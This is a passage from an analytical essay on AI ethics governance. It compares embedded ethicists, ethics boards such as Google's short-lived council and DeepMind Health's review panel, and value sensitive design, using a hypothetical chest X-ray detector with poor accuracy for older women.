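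Some experiences were better. One interviewee credited a principal investigator with making sure that colleagues heard and valued the ethics team. In another project, a data scientist ran hackathons that helped the team develop a shared commitment to justice without an embedded ethicist. Committed leadership may matter as much as embedding in some projects. The interviews are good evidence of how ethics teams lose influence, but they covered only 17 people from two consortia, so they can't show how common this is. Only two of the 17 were principal investigators or project leads, so the people with the most power had little chance to explain their decisions.

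### Ethics staff in technology companies

Much of the evidence from companies is older. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and observed industry events in 2022. Four of the 25 worked on machine learning without a focus on ethics. Many of the ethics staff belonged to specialist teams that advised product teams, so they were not embedded ethicists in the Munich group's sense, but they also had to persuade developers they could not overrule.

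Ethics staff faced three main barriers. Companies put product launches first, so managers resisted advice that would cause delay, and product teams often asked for advice only after training a model. Companies also rewarded staff for measurable results such as revenue or user numbers, whereas the benefits of preventing harm are hard to measure. One intern had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it, and never saw evidence that strong. Finally, frequent reorganisations, which gave the same intern three bosses in three months, broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on in place of authority.

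Product teams were mostly friendly, and ethics staff sometimes succeeded. One woman told Ali and colleagues that she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers. Instead, she offered to help them make a better product. This approach works only for harms that engineers will recognise as defects.

Speaking more bluntly could be risky. A man who had started his company's ethics work left because he expected to become the whistleblower if a problem surfaced near a launch, and he saw no protections for himself. Interviewees thought people from marginalised groups often faced more of this pressure, partly because their experience of discrimination made them feel obliged to speak.

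Many of them mentioned Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020. Her managers had wanted her to withdraw a research paper about the risks of large language models or publish it without the names of Google's staff. Gebru said Google fired her after she set conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her offer to resign. Its head of AI, Jeff Dean, said the paper had not met the company's standard for publication. In both accounts, a senior ethicist left after a dispute with her employer over what she could publish. Gebru led a research group and was not embedded in a product team, so her case is mainly a warning about working for the company whose technology one criticises.

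Ali and her co-authors, one of whom worked at Google Research, contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The sample may therefore miss some of the worst cases, though it may also overrepresent people with a grievance. It cannot show how many ethics staff face retaliation.

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) reported similar findings in a later study, *Minimum Viable Ethics*. They interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics in industry or had done so within the previous three years. These staff had often managed to make documentation and checks before release a routine part of development, but still struggled to change the products. They did best when they could present a concern as a matter of product quality or regulatory compliance. Ahlawat and her co-authors call the result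 "minimum viable ethics" because it leaves little room for objections that fit neither description. Tigard's business case for embedded ethics could also leave little room for such objections.

Ahlawat and her co-authors asked directly about effects on products but had to rely on what ethics staff told them. Neither they nor the other researchers tested whether a system built with an embedded ethicist was safer or fairer than a comparable system built without one. Such a test would be difficult because teams that welcome an ethicist may already be more careful than others. A funder with many similar projects could still try it by randomly assigning ethicists to some of them and having outsiders assess all the finished systems.

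## Embedded ethicists compared with ethics boards and value sensitive design

The alternatives to embedding share some of its weaknesses. An ethics board is a committee, inside or outside an organisation, that is separate from the development team and reviews projects or policies. In value sensitive design, designers identify the values of the people a technology affects and turn those values into design requirements. The table shows how each usually works.

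| | Embedded ethicist | Ethics board | Value sensitive design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the ethical judgement | The ethicist, with the developers | The board's members | The designers, after consulting the people affected |
| When | From planning onwards | At set meetings or a formal review, often late | Throughout the design process |
| Access to the work | Regular meetings and informal contact | Whatever the organisation agrees to show | Full access, as the designers do the work |
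| Who pays | A research grant or the host | Usually the organisation under review | The project |
| Who can veto | The lead developer, unless the team shares decisions | Managers, unless the rules give the board a veto | The project's managers |
| How outsiders can check | A report, within the limits of confidentiality | The board's reports, if it publishes any | The requirements and test results, if the team publishes them |

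### Ethics boards

McLennan and colleagues object to relying on ethics committees mainly because the committees see medical AI too late. By the time a committee reviews a trial, the developers have already chosen the training data and what the model should predict, and changing either could mean starting again. This is a good reason not to wait for the clinical trial, but an organisation could ask a board to review the design much earlier. A research ethics committee can also generally refuse to approve a trial, which an embedded ethicist can't do. McLennan and his co-authors don't want to replace these committees, and they expect embedded ethicists to help teams comply with them meaningfully.

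Company advisory boards often have no such power. In March 2019 Google announced an external council to discuss hard questions about its AI work, such as facial recognition. Walker (2019) wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that its eight members would meet four times that year and that Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions. The members were unpaid, and Google's developers were free to ignore their recommendations, as Biddle and colleagues point out.

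Nearly 2,500 Google employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, from the company's AI ethics council because they objected to her views on LGBT people, immigration and the environment. Google ended the council nine days after announcing it.

MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* collected reactions from a dozen experts. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme, doubted that four meetings a year could change how Google developed its products. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness said such a body needed the authority to refuse projects. Meg Leta Jones, who studies technology policy, said ethics boards are "nobody's day job". Her remark seems to support embedding, although she also rejected "friendly in-house partnerships" and wanted to give power to companies' antagonists instead.

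Google closed the council because of a dispute over its membership, so nobody learned how the company would have treated unwelcome advice. The members earned their living elsewhere, but this independence gave them no way to keep the council open. The employees who signed the petition influenced Google more that week than the council did.

DeepMind Health had a much stronger board, a panel of independent reviewers. DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought in 2014, set up the health unit and the panel in 2016. The unit's main product was Streams, an app that alerted hospital staff to patients with acute kidney injury. Streams did not use AI at the time, but the unit was researching AI for reading eye scans and planning radiotherapy.

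In its first annual report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) said that its nine members had signed no non-disclosure agreements and could speak to the press whenever they wished. The company gave them £50,000 a year to spend as they saw fit, and they hired lawyers, clinicians and security analysts without needing its approval. The analysts found 11 weaknesses in the company's systems, ten of them minor. An embedded ethicist would have far less freedom to speak under the 2022 proposal, which requires ethicists to keep the secrets of the company they work with.

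DeepMind acted on much of the panel's advice. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) reported that the company had published more of its hospital contracts, dealt with the security problems and greatly expanded its work with patients. But the panel found for the second year running that the company had not properly explained its relationship with Google to the public. This was probably the most awkward subject for DeepMind, and advice alone had not been enough to get the company to explain it properly.

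The panel also came too late to prevent the unit's most serious controversy. In late 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had sent DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients for testing Streams. The UK's Information Commissioner ruled in 2017 that the trust had failed to comply with data protection law. The panel's lawyers found no evidence that DeepMind had breached confidence and considered any data protection failings during testing a matter for the trust. An ethicist working with the Streams team in 2015 might have asked why a test needed so many records. Even after 2016 the reviewers' knowledge had gaps. One of them, Eileen Burbidge, told Quartz that they had not discussed with DeepMind how its plans for the Royal Free had changed.

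The reviewers worked unpaid to show their independence, but the growing workload made this hard to sustain. In 2018 they agreed with DeepMind on an honorarium of £6,157 a year each. They also agreed to give the company at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report, and to let its head of applied AI have the final say on new members. Payment and notice are reasonable, since few people can work for nothing indefinitely and a company should have a chance to correct mistakes. Control over appointments is a greater threat to independence, because a company could gradually replace its critics.

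In November 2018, *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced that the Streams team would join Google. DeepMind said that DeepMind Health's review panel focused too much on the UK and was "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, said that members had questioned their access to information, the power of their recommendations and DeepMind's independence from Google. The panel could criticise the company in public, but it was as vulnerable to reorganisation as the corporate ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed.

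Willem and colleagues report that technical team members often wished embedded researchers could take over tasks they associated with an external advisory board, such as judging the ethics of the team's research. The Munich group resists this. Its members will give some advice of this kind, but they want to agree on the limits of their role in advance so that they have time to study the technology's wider effects.

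Independence is a better reason to resist replacing ethics boards with embedded ethicists, because an ethicist who helped plan a study should not also approve it. The group's project on biomarkers for skin disease had advisory boards as well as embedded researchers, so a project can have both.

### Value sensitive design

The information scientist Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed value sensitive design, which involves three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual investigation, designers work out whom the technology will affect, which values are at stake and what those values mean in practice. In the empirical investigation, they use methods such as interviews, surveys and observation to learn what these people care about and how they would use the technology. In the technical investigation, they examine which features of the system support or hinder those values and look for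 a better design. They go back and forth between the three.

Value sensitive design aims to turn a value into something engineers can build. For a camera that monitors patients at night, privacy might lead to a standard that only the nurses on duty may watch. The engineers could then require the system to check each viewer against the duty roster and delete the recordings every morning. An outsider can test whether the system meets these requirements, but would find it harder to check the advice an ethicist gave in a meeting.

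In *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice*, Bleher and Braun credit value sensitive design for combining the values of the people affected with knowledge from several disciplines. But designers may consult the wrong people, and the method gives them little help deciding which values are good or which should prevail when two conflict. Bleher and Braun conclude that value sensitive design needs links to political, legal or social governance. Such links would also make its requirements harder for a manager to drop, since a legal duty is harder to ignore than a wish expressed in a workshop.

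Even the right people can give misleading answers if designers show them too little. Shilton and Anderson, in *Blended, not Bossy*, describe focus groups for an app that tracked cyclists' routes in Los Angeles. Few of the cyclists raised privacy concerns, and some developers took this as evidence that users didn't care about privacy. But the prototypes showed only what would appear on the screen, not how easily somebody could share, steal or sell a record of the cyclists' homes, workplaces and daily journeys.

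Shilton and Anderson consider who should take on the ethical role in a design team: users, outside experts they call "values advocates", ordinary designers, or technical leaders with a strong moral commitment. Users know their own needs but may not understand the system. A values advocate, who does much the same job as an embedded ethicist, can recognise conflicts that have come up in other projects. But Shilton and Anderson found that it took years to build enough trust with two of their teams, and they warn that designers may use an advocate as an excuse to leave users out.

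Designers can also discover problems through their own routine work. In one project, staff who tried out webcams in their office realised that the network they were developing would copy the footage across many servers, and they pointed the cameras at the ceiling or out of the window. But people without training in ethics will miss some problems, especially those that affect people unlike themselves.

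Technical leaders have the authority that the others lack. At one research centre, lead scientists used persuasion, their position and their control over funding to influence how projects treated ethics. They also required an ethics check before anyone could use the centre's equipment. Shilton and Anderson conclude that a team needs all these people. Their examples suggest that an embedded ethicist should look for a committed leader before joining a project, though the ethicist may lose that leader's protection when the leader leaves.

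McLennan and colleagues treat value sensitive design as compatible with embedded ethics, suggesting that embedded ethicists and developers could adapt products to the ethical culture of clinics through "tailored value-sensitive designs". An ethicist could help choose whom to interview and notice when engineers quietly drop a requirement. Value sensitive design would give the ethicist a more definite procedure, which Bleher and Braun found missing from embedded ethics, but the ethicist and the designers would still answer to the same project leader.

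### One X-ray detector and a deadline

One of the Munich group's projects tested models for detecting anomalies in chest X-rays. Willem and colleagues report that the difference in performance between men and women was larger among old patients than young ones, which put older women at a particular disadvantage. A team that compared only men with women, or only old patients with young ones, could miss how poorly the models performed for older women. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that another model performed better on men's X-rays than on women's in every dataset.

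Suppose a company plans to release such a detector to hospitals in six weeks, but the detector misses more disease in women over 65 than in any other group. Correcting this would take another three months.

An embedded ethicist who had compared results by age and sex together would probably notice the problem first. The ethicist could propose delaying the release, excluding older women from it, or including a clear warning to radiologists. A good ethicist would also ask whether the detector still helps older women more than no detector would, since a delay could harm them too. But if the lead developer decides to release it without a warning, the ethicist can only object and ask the team to record the disagreement. Hospitals might never see that record if the company treats it as confidential.

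A board that meets every three months might not meet before the release. If it did, the company might show it only the average accuracy, which could look excellent. Reviewers with the powers of DeepMind Health's panel could commission their own test and publish the results, giving hospitals a reason to wait. They still couldn't stop the release unless the company had given them that power.

A team using value sensitive design might have identified older women as an affected group at the start. Interviews with them would probably not have revealed the problem, because patients can't see a detector's error rates, just as the cyclists couldn't see where their data went. The technical investigation would be more useful, because the team could limit how much more disease the detector may miss in any combination of age and sex than in patients overall. The detector would then fail a test the company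 had chosen, and a manager would have to waive that limit to meet the deadline. The detector might still pass if nobody had thought to combine age and sex.

### Adding a separate reviewer

A project could pair an embedded ethicist with a reviewer who has no part in building the product. In the X-ray example, the ethicist could find the problem early and explain it to the reviewer, who could state it bluntly because they would not have to keep working with the engineers. Bak and colleagues propose something similar, an external ethicist who checks the embedded ethicists' analysis, but this check would not by itself delay a release.

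The ethicist would need the right to refer a serious dispute to an outside reviewer, and the company would have to postpone the release until the reviewer replied, perhaps within ten working days. The reviewer would also need access to the test results for each group of patients and the freedom to publish a short opinion. A permanent veto may be unnecessary, because few companies would want to sell hospitals a detector after a published warning that it fails older women. A public funder or a group of hospitals should appoint and pay the reviewer, so that the company can't end the arrangement when it reorganises.

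This would cost more than embedding alone, and many projects already can't afford the full-time post that Willem and colleagues recommend. DeepMind Health's panel overspent its £50,000 budget by £9,315, according to Quartz, although its members were unpaid. Paying nine reviewers the agreed rate would have added about £55,000 a year. A small project would need only one part-time reviewer, and several projects could share the cost, but the reviewer would still need time to understand each system.

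The arrangement could also damage the trust that makes embedding useful, because engineers may say less in front of an ethicist who can take a dispute outside the team. Limiting the ethicist to referring test results and formal decisions, not half-finished ideas, would reduce this risk. The ethicist may also leave the hardest objections to the reviewer, while the reviewer assumes that an ethicist who works with the team every week would have raised them.
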